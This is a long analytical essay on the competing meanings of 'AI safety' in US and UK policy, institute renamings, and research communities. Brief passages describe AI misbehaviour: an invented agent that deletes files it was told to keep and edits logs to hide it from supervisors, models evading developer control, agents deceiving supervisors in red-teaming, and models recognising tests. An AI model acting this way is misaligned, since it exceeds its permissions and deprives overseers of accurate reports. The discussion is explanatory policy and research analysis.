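The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. It consists of five principles with no legal force, the first of which is that people should be protected from "unsafe or ineffective systems". One example under this principle is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program performed worse than its designers claimed and wore out staff with false alarms. Separate principles cover discrimination and privacy. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces this approach to conventional safety science because the approach aims to keep risk within acceptable limits during normal use.

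Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government acknowledged that "AI safety" had no "universally agreed definition" and suggested defining it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological or economic, so the definition covered almost any harm from AI. The organisers gave the summit itself a narrower scope, concentrating on misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them, and leaving bias and job losses mainly to other international meetings.

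California's legislature passed a much narrower bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Wang describes the bill as aimed at existential risk. That fits some supporters' motives better than the bill's wording, since an attack on a power grid could do $500 million of damage without threatening humanity.

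Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models and ignored whether anyone was using a system in a risky setting or for important decisions. His objection is close to the Blueprint's idea of safety. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

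SB 1047's title began with "Safe and Secure Innovation", while SB 53 is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The new title is accurate because the law mostly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents.

The most recent of the five texts is *AI safety*, an October 2026 briefing for British MPs by Elizabeth Rough of the House of Commons Library. Rough describes AI safety broadly as ways of mitigating potential risks from AI. The risks she lists include biased medical tools, decisions nobody can explain, cybercrime, engineered viruses and a superintelligence that does not share human values.

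The table applies the five texts to some invented cases. The entries are interpretations of the wording.

| Does this harm count? | AI Bill of Rights | UK summit papers | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Commons Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfair decisions about loans** | Yes, under a separate principle | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **A faulty hospital system kills one patient** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
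| **A model helps make a nerve agent that kills hundreds** | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A model escapes control and does $2 billion of damage** | Doubtful | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| **A model escapes control and does $1 million of damage** | Doubtful | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The three broad texts are not binding, and the only one in force as law is among the narrowest. It is easier for a government to adopt a broad definition when no company has to follow it. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which is binding and also protects fundamental rights. Britain may eventually produce another. Rough notes that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety. But that power is aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it by October.

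### One model under two texts

Wang argues that a model could be safe under SB 1047 and fail the Blueprint's test, or the other way round. The same is true of SB 53. Suppose a county office uses a large language model to sort applications for disability benefits. The model marks down letters written in poor English, and in one year 4,000 people wrongly lose their benefits and some of them become seriously ill. This system is ineffective, discriminatory and probably unsafe under the Blueprint, but it poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the harm comes from thousands of separate decisions and involves no weapon, crime or escape from control.

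Suppose the developer then fixes the fault, and independent auditors find that the office treats applicants fairly, so the system passes the Blueprint's test. Later, researchers discover that anyone with direct access to the same model can get expert help in making a nerve agent. Nothing has changed at the county office, but the developer now has a catastrophic risk to deal with under California's SB 53. The Blueprint's tests apply to a system in a particular job, while SB 53 is about what the underlying model can do anywhere. A strict reader could still say that the Blueprint covers the nerve agent case, since it says designers should guard against foreseeable misuse.

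### The summit and its critics

At the 2023 summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called for attention to human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. The declaration lists safety alongside these concerns, so the word was apparently not meant to include them. But because the meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", readers could easily conclude that everything in the declaration was AI safety. In the chair's statement, the UK government called misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing" and recorded a separate discussion of wider effects on society.

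Some critics found the summit's focus too narrow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had asked beforehand for a broad definition of AI safety, and had classed discrimination in sifting job applications as an accident, alongside self-driving car crashes. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics called the summit a missed opportunity because it left out people whom AI was already affecting. In a speech in London that week, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "Is that not existential for her?"

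Others, especially those who feared that AI would cause human extinction, thought the word had already stretched too far. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Semafor in March 2024 that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair were different projects that needed different names. He suspected that bias researchers were widening the term to end efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint, replied that AI safety had always been a broad field and that Britain was the one changing the definition, by narrowing it to technical questions about future systems.

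### "Woke AI"

By then the dispute had reached the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of executives, academics and others who advise the White House. The committee held a panel discussion that month on what AI safety should include. One attendee told Semafor of a worry that the wider definition grouped political subjects, such as moderating online content, with unpolitical ones, such as preventing bioweapons, and that "AI safety" might then come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

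Weeks earlier, for example, Google's Gemini model had produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund told Semafor that people were deliberately confusing the survival of civilisation with the number of headscarves in pictures of car mechanics. By June, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), "AI safety" had become like "election integrity", which everyone supports but each side understands differently.

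Joe Biden's executive order on AI was an obvious target because it covered so much. Wang lists civil rights, lost jobs, biosecurity and foreign access to computing among its subjects. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas", and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. The repeal removed the requirement for developers to report their safety tests along with the passages on discrimination. The person at the committee's panel discussion had described roughly this danger.

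A narrower term might not have fared much better, because Republicans also attacked the idea that AI threatens humanity. Vice President J. D. Vance combined the two attacks in a speech at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, and he later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He cited the Gemini pictures as a warning against ideological bias. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety regulation, since the rules might protect the company from competitors. That suspicion is unrelated to "woke AI" and applies equally to the narrowest definition of safety.

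### The new names

Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle sounded like Vance. At the Munich Security Conference, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he added that AI's benefits depended on dealing with its risks. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that ministers wanted to please Washington. Security had been part of the project from the start. The UK government's summit statement on testing AI models had put national security first among the areas to examine, ahead of the safety of the population and harms to society.

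The American institute dropped "safety" from its name on 3 June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The complaint is odd because the same statement gives the centre mostly national security work, but it signalled to Republicans that the centre would not police what chatbots say.

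A new name doesn't necessarily mean new work. The table compares what each government announced with what the institutes had been doing.

| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped** | Bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus | Privacy and workforce skills, which are missing from the new list of tasks |
| **Kept** | Tests for help with weapons and hacking, research on models that act on their own | Voluntary testing agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
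| **Added** | A team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images | Tests of foreign models, a role in opposing foreign regulation of American companies |

The British change was smaller. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the beginning. That was mostly true of its research but not of its original brief. According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak had said as prime minister that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

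Kyle (2025) explained how the work would be divided in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in the department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and efforts to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. The institute would keep monitoring dangers that come "from the models themselves", with no criminal involved. It has done so, for example in its replays of Mythos 5's attack in 2026, which were about rogue AI. Some social research also continued, including a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions. The AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and its description of its mission doesn't mention security except in the institute's name. The mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

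CAISI also kept its core work, and in July 2026 it joined its British counterpart in testing Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But in a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) writes that one of the centre's leaders, a former Anthropic researcher, left after four days in April, and that the next resigned in July after three months. He also cites press reports that the centre was blocked from publishing some of its assessments. Khanna opposes the administration and is largely repeating newspaper reports, but the departures alone would disrupt a small agency more than a new name would.

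Lutnick had promised to end censorship carried out in the name of security. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Political bias thus returned to the centre's remit under another heading, but only for Chinese models. In his letter, Khanna complains that the centre has reportedly stopped publishing those findings as well.

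### For and against "security"

The word "security" has the advantage of implying an opponent. Voters who disagree about bias in chatbots mostly agree about terrorists, fraudsters and people who make images of child abuse, and Kyle argued that the new name matched what the public expected. Both institutes also survived a change of government, the British one from Conservative to Labour and the American one from Biden to Trump. But the British institute still had "safety" in its name at the time, so only the American case provides much evidence for changing the name.

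There is also a practical argument for a security approach. Testers need experts and secret information to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work. Security agencies have these, and universities mostly don't. Security methods also suit AI agents that look for ways around their safeguards.

Many accidents involve no attacker. If a hospital's AI system gives a patient the wrong dose by mistake, nobody has breached security. Leaving such accidents to an existing regulator, such as Britain's medicines regulator, is reasonable for a system with one job, but less so for a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and councils all use, because each regulator sees only the uses in its own sector.

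Governments can leave social harms out of "AI safety" even more easily. Most of what Britain has dropped concerns these harms, since its AI Security Institute gave up its focus on bias but kept its research on models that misbehave by themselves. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers were turning from safety to national security.

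The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the power of technology companies, pointed to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It warned that advanced AI models have their own security weaknesses and could endanger the armed forces that adopt them. An institute that works closely with the military may find it awkward to give that warning. Wang adds that treating AI as a contest with China makes safety sound like a matter of winning, although a more hostile rivalry could make a catastrophe more likely.

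### Frankenstein and guardrails

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Vance responded on the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him mocking executives who announce that they have built Frankenstein and want a world government to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, adding that if it was too late for that, they should give other companies the tools to defend themselves.

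CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) paired Vance's remark with a headline about AI escaping human control, which makes it read as a warning about rogue machines. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, saw a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy. Vance's words support either reading, because he never said whether he thought the monster was real. But he held the maker responsible, as Mary Shelley did, and so used a famous image of a rogue creation to make a point about corporate duty.

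His position on regulation was less clear. He told companies not to come to the government for rules, but IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some, as long as America stayed ahead of China. He complained that companies could not get defensive tools from Anthropic, although Platformer had reported that the administration required American developers to restrict their models' hacking abilities. Sina Finance's *万斯谈AI* (2026), a short Chinese news summary, reports that two weeks later he ruled out a *Terminator* scenario and said that companies must answer for the safety of their products. If the summary is accurate, he rejected the rogue-AI meaning of "AI safety" and accepted the product meaning.

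Trump's language changed more. On 14 September he called recent fears about AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", Global News reported in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

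Trump's shift in the autumn was smaller than it sounds. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes him as already accepting some regulation in March, with gestures toward child safety and electricity prices, only three months after he had tried to stop the states from regulating AI. He had therefore accepted some rules about ordinary harms before he called the larger fears a hoax. Only his tone about those fears changed in the autumn, and he has so far committed to very little.

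The parties no longer consistently favor one meaning either. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), published by the public broadcaster NPR, describes many competing groups where people often imagine two sides. The six people in its main picture have little in common. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about machines that escape control, and Amodei gives similar warnings while building AI. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, is mainly concerned with discrimination and the power of large companies. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed SB 1047 because she thought it would hurt research. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of fearmongering, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, wants to rein in the technology companies. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center divides the debate into three groups, which it calls accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics.

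Bannon and Sacks are both on Trump's side of politics. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley who worry about jobs, children and the power of a small elite, and would restrict minors' access to chatbots or the building of data centres. Nelson had predicted something like this in 2024, saying that protecting young people's mental health and older people's savings had support in both parties. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon was even on the same side of an AI bill as Elizabeth Warren, one of the most left-wing Senate Democrats.

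## What each meaning does to research

A researcher who picks one meaning of "AI safety" may spend years on the work that goes with it. In the case of the household robot that scalded a child, someone who treats safety as a product matter would give the robot thousands of ordinary and foolish requests, count the dangerous results and look for warnings that owners would follow. Someone who wants to prevent accidents would study the sensor's errors and collect reports from other homes to learn which small faults tend to occur together. Someone who worries about rogue AI would investigate why the robot switched off the valve, whether it would do the same in another task, and whether it would hide this from its owners.

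Some methods are useful under all three meanings. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem before it hurts anyone. A red team can look for chatbot replies that would endanger a teenager, odd inputs that confuse a hospital system, or situations where an agent deceives its supervisors.

Research on corrigibility is relevant only to AI safety in the rogue-AI sense. Researchers study how to design an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off even when its goal gives it a reason to resist, as in the off-switch game. This work doesn't help with limescale or an unfair loan decision, because neither involves a system that resists correction.

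### What safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the mostly peer-reviewed literature to check whether most safety researchers study rogue machines, as newspaper readers might expect. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following references from 11 influential papers, then narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383.

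Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example an image classifier that fails when a photograph is blurred or when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards, and included the papers that discuss extinction directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare most of this work to reliability engineering in aviation and nuclear power, so in practice a good deal of "AI safety" research is accident prevention. All of the papers would count as safety research under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *What Is AI Safety?*, which covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI.

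The search favoured this result. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for the word finds papers by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The search also missed most preprints and all the discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people who worry about rogue AI publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their review is good evidence that a large body of safety research has nothing to do with rogue machines, but it can't show what share of the field that research makes up.

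### Safety and ethics

Studies of how researchers divide usually compare two groups, AI safety and AI ethics. In these studies, "AI safety" covers both rogue AI and a lot of accident prevention. AI ethics researchers focus mainly on fairness, accountability, privacy and the social harms AI causes now. Like people who use "AI safety" to mean product safety, they are concerned with those AI is already hurting, though many of them blame institutions and history as well as sellers.

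In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured who writes papers with whom. From 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

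They report that 83.1 percent of the links joined researchers in the same field. Their figures imply that it would have been about 51 percent if the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, so the separation is real. But it is probably less sharp than 83 percent suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stayed inside their own field. For every link between the fields, that makes about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so the overall share within a field is

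(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

This matches the published figure, and the sum includes only two categories. Yet 51 percent of authors in the network had a mixed record, with keywords from both fields. The calculation apparently either left them out or assigned each one to a single field. Many of them may work mostly in one field, since one keyword from the other is enough to make an author's record mixed, but they are still the people most likely to work across the two.

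Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53 percent when the labels were shuffled at random. The concentration is therefore mostly a result of how co-authorship works in any field, since a few people write with a great many others. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five links or fewer, compared with 21.5 percent under shuffled labels. That gap is not enormous, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare it with the distance between two other specialties, such as translation and speech recognition, which might be just as far apart.

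Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh followed *AI Safety for Everyone* with a study of whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers engage with each other's work in print. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) covers 3,555 papers, about half from each field. A language model rated how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both, and 95.4 percent of the papers rated low on both counts. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 32 papers attacked it, 26 of them from ethics. The public quarrel over whether talk of extinction distracts from bias therefore rarely appears in research papers.

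Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this silence as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their ratings can't show whether a topic was left out deliberately or was irrelevant to the paper. A paper on blurred photographs, for example, has little reason to discuss racial bias in hiring. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because the two researchers' own scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

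The fields do share some problems but approach them differently. Ethics researchers want a bank's AI system to give a useful explanation to someone it has refused a loan, while safety researchers want to trace the computation inside the model that led to the refusal. Researchers who work across both fields pay little attention to some other problems. Of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined ideas from both, only six dealt with how AI systems that are safe individually can fail together. The collection of papers ended in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

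Neither study covers much accident prevention as safety engineers practise it, because specialists in aircraft or hospital safety mostly publish elsewhere. The evidence therefore supports a division into two groups, but doesn't show how far safety engineers are from either.

### Forums, careers and donors

Co-authorship figures show that a community exists but not how it formed. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four activities of the community that formed around catastrophic risk: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

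One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do some good. The student joins a campus group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate the future of humanity. These lead the student to take a job building language models at a technology company and to spend spare time reading forum papers on how to make such models safer. At each step the student meets people who already have the same worry, and some of them later advise governments or judge grant applications.

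Donors made this path easier to follow. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruism and related causes, including AI risk. The fund collapsed with his exchange, FTX, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving. Other donors had stayed. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so non-profits depend heavily on such donors. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, also grew about twentyfold in three years.

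A small community can work fast, but it may miss what outsiders know. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. David Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at those conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

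Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community. Any young field has mentors, meeting places and patrons, so without a similar study of AI ethics it is hard to say what is unusual here. Their article also appeared in a critical issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish, as Hendrix reported in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). None of this makes their description wrong. But explaining how a belief spread doesn't show whether it is true, since true beliefs can spread through forums and grants as easily as false ones.

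### Safetywashing

Once a label brings in money and goodwill, people have a reason to apply it loosely. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean passing off ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. Developers often measure safety with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can announce a safer model without doing any safety work.

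To find out how common this is, Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum captured about 71 percent of the variation between models and became each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, the measure of agreement is

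ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety, four of them differ by one place. The squared differences therefore sum to 4, and ρ is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8.

The table gives some of the results. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher means safer.

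| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on overseeing very capable AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating people equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
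| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The top four in the table tracked it more closely than the ability tests tracked one another, where the average correlation was 0.68. The results don't favour one meaning of safety. Most tests of bias measured something separate from capability, while tests for research on overseeing very capable AI mostly did not. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more inclined to flatter users.

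TruthfulQA scores also correlated with capability, at 0.70, among base models, which have not yet had the further training that makes them chatbots. This makes it less likely, at least for this benchmark, that the two scores rise together because companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford more safety work. Such spending could produce high correlations even if the benchmarks measured safety well.

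A property that correlates strongly with capability can still be important, since it is good news if better models repeat fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues object to where effort and credit go, and want safety researchers to work on problems that more capable models will still have, or will have more severely. They go too far when they conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from imagined dangers to research problems, is counterproductive. A danger can be real even if current benchmarks fail to isolate it. Most of these researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is one of them and has separately called the enthusiasm for studying models' inner workings misguided. They therefore have a side in the argument over which research should be called safety research.

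Their models are long out of date and the correlations may have changed, but doubts about safety tests have since spread among researchers in both fields. In about three-quarters of the 163 papers that crossed the boundary, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found questions about what such tests can establish. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers warned that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not". A capable model might also score well on safety by recognising that it is being tested, as newer models may have done in the British replays of Mythos 5's hacking episode.

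Transformer uses "safety-washing" for a different practice, in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, present themselves as the responsible people to build it, and conclude that they must build it quickly. That accusation is about motives, which are much harder to measure than benchmark scores.

### Grades for present and future harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on both kinds of danger. For the July edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table includes two of those areas.

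| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D− | F |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The companies average about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety on the institute's scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1. No company did better on existential safety than on current harms. Four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Not answering may have lowered their grades, but Meta and Z.ai did answer and still got an F for existential safety.

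Companies may have stronger reasons to deal with present harms than with the risk of rogue AI, because customers can sue over present harms and regulators can impose fines. Companies therefore want research on product safety, while demand for research on rogue AI comes mostly from worried staff and donors.

The grades may also reflect how difficult the two subjects are. Reviewers can judge current harms partly by how products behave, but they have to judge existential safety largely by plans for systems that nobody has built. They called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that detecting dangerous behaviour does not prevent it. By that standard, a company could do everything researchers know how to do and still fail. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, so a high bar is expected. The current harms area also covers more than consumer protection, since the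 reviewers raised military uses of AI there.

### Does the label direct the money?

Ethics and safety researchers would probably have published separately whatever their work was called, though the phrase "AI safety" may have helped send money to one of the two groups. Yudkowsky's institute was at work well before the phrase caught on, and the two main ethics conferences started in 2018 under names of their own. The groups also differ in training. Many ethics researchers draw on social science and law, while safety researchers rely more on mathematics and computer science, and engineers complain that a call for "justice" gives them little to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller's data cannot settle whether the phrase caused the split, because they begin in 2020, when both communities already existed.

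The largest donors also seem to care more about the danger than about whether the work is called "safety". Coefficient Giving describes its grants as for "navigating transformative AI", without using the word "safety" in that phrase. In 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk at length, although donors and researchers had worried about it for years. Krueger says the community intended a milder label to help recruit people whom talk of extinction would have put off, and it may have done so.

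The label probably has more influence on people with less settled interests, such as students choosing a subject and grant applicants. Ren and colleagues suspect that some researchers describe ordinary capabilities work as safety to please funders, and that work by famous safety researchers counts as safety almost automatically. They did not measure how common either practice is. If both are common, safety funding partly changes how researchers describe their work and has less effect on what they work on.

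Wang sees a benefit in the vagueness and calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. Officials drafting an executive order may cooperate this way, but it is harder to see among researchers, because papers in each field seldom engage with the other.

A funder could test fairly cheaply whether the label "AI safety" affects funding. It could send reviewers identical proposals, for instance on catching errors in medical scans, with half labeled "AI safety" and half labeled "reliability". If the safety version won more grants, the label would be affecting which work gets funded. Testing the label's effect on researchers would take years, because someone would have to follow those who win safety grants to see whether they change what they study or only how they describe it.

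## Should the term be wide, narrow or split?

Several writers disagree about what the term "AI safety" should cover. Some want it to include every effort to reduce harm from AI. Others want to return it to its meaning in safety engineering, or to split it into several more precise terms.

Three invented cases make the proposals easier to compare. A company's hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men because it learned from the company's past decisions. A chatbot keeps a depressed user talking late into the night and agrees that the user's friends don't care, and the depression gets worse. An AI agent repairing a company's software deletes files it was told to leave alone, then edits the log to hide this from its supervisors. The files turn out to be worthless, so the deletion hurts nobody.

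### The argument for a wide definition

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make the most careful case for a wide term. They compare three definitions of AI safety as a field of research.

| Definition | A project belongs to AI safety if it... | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide** | aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems | Work on AI with some other aim, such as new forms of political representation |
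| **Catastrophic** | aims to prevent catastrophes from future AI systems | Bias, privacy and most other present harms |
| **Engineering** | uses the methods of safety engineering | Philosophy, forecasts and much work on policy |

They think many researchers claim to use the wide definition but work with a narrower one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, began with a broad definition, then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risks.

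None of the three definitions matches a public meaning of "AI safety". The catastrophic definition is broader than the rogue AI meaning because it also covers terrorists who use AI to make a weapon. The engineering definition resembles the accident meaning, but it depends on a project's method, so it would include an engineer's hazard analysis of a rogue agent and exclude a lawyer's plan for preventing car crashes. The product meaning has no counterpart, because none of the definitions depends on whether anybody sold the system. The wide definition covers all three public meanings, but it also covers harms that don't breach a seller's duty, such as a few companies gaining too much wealth and power.

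Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose among the definitions using a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. They ask what it would be best for a term to mean, given what people need it for. In their view, a definition of "AI safety" should both explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help reduce the harm that AI causes.

They argue that the wide definition does the first job best. Some safety researchers write software that detects unusual inputs, while others ask whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to seek power. These projects share no method, and the software has no special connection to catastrophe, but both aim to reduce harm from AI. The wide definition also makes connections easier to see. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text, so a researcher who studies only the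 bomb-making instructions may miss something useful.

This is a good argument against the narrow definitions, though a shared aim may not be enough to make a field. Brake designers, doctors who treat asthma and campaigners against drunk driving all reduce the harm that cars do, but they have little reason to read one another's papers. For AI safety to be one field, the kinds of AI harm have to be more closely connected than that. Hate speech and bomb-making are, but researchers have to study particular harms to find out how closely they are connected.

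### Does the definition reduce harm?

For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. Members of the wide community rank projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and officials consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. The catastrophic community does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the engineering community considers only engineering. The wide community prevents the most harm because it never has to reject a good project for falling outside its definition.

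But the ranking by merit comes from the description of the wide community, not from its definition of AI safety. A definition settles which projects belong to a field, but not which of them get money. In an invented example, a funder can afford three of six equally expensive projects. Three concern catastrophes and would prevent 10, 7 and 2 units of harm. The other three concern social harms and would prevent 9, 6 and 1.

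| What "AI safety" covers | How the funder chooses | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | By merit | 10 + 9 + 7 = 26 |
| Catastrophes only | By merit, within AI safety | 10 + 7 + 2 = 19 |
| Everything | By how soon results will appear, which favours the social harms | 9 + 6 + 1 = 16 |
| Catastrophes only, with social harms under another name | By merit, across both fields | 10 + 9 + 7 = 26 |

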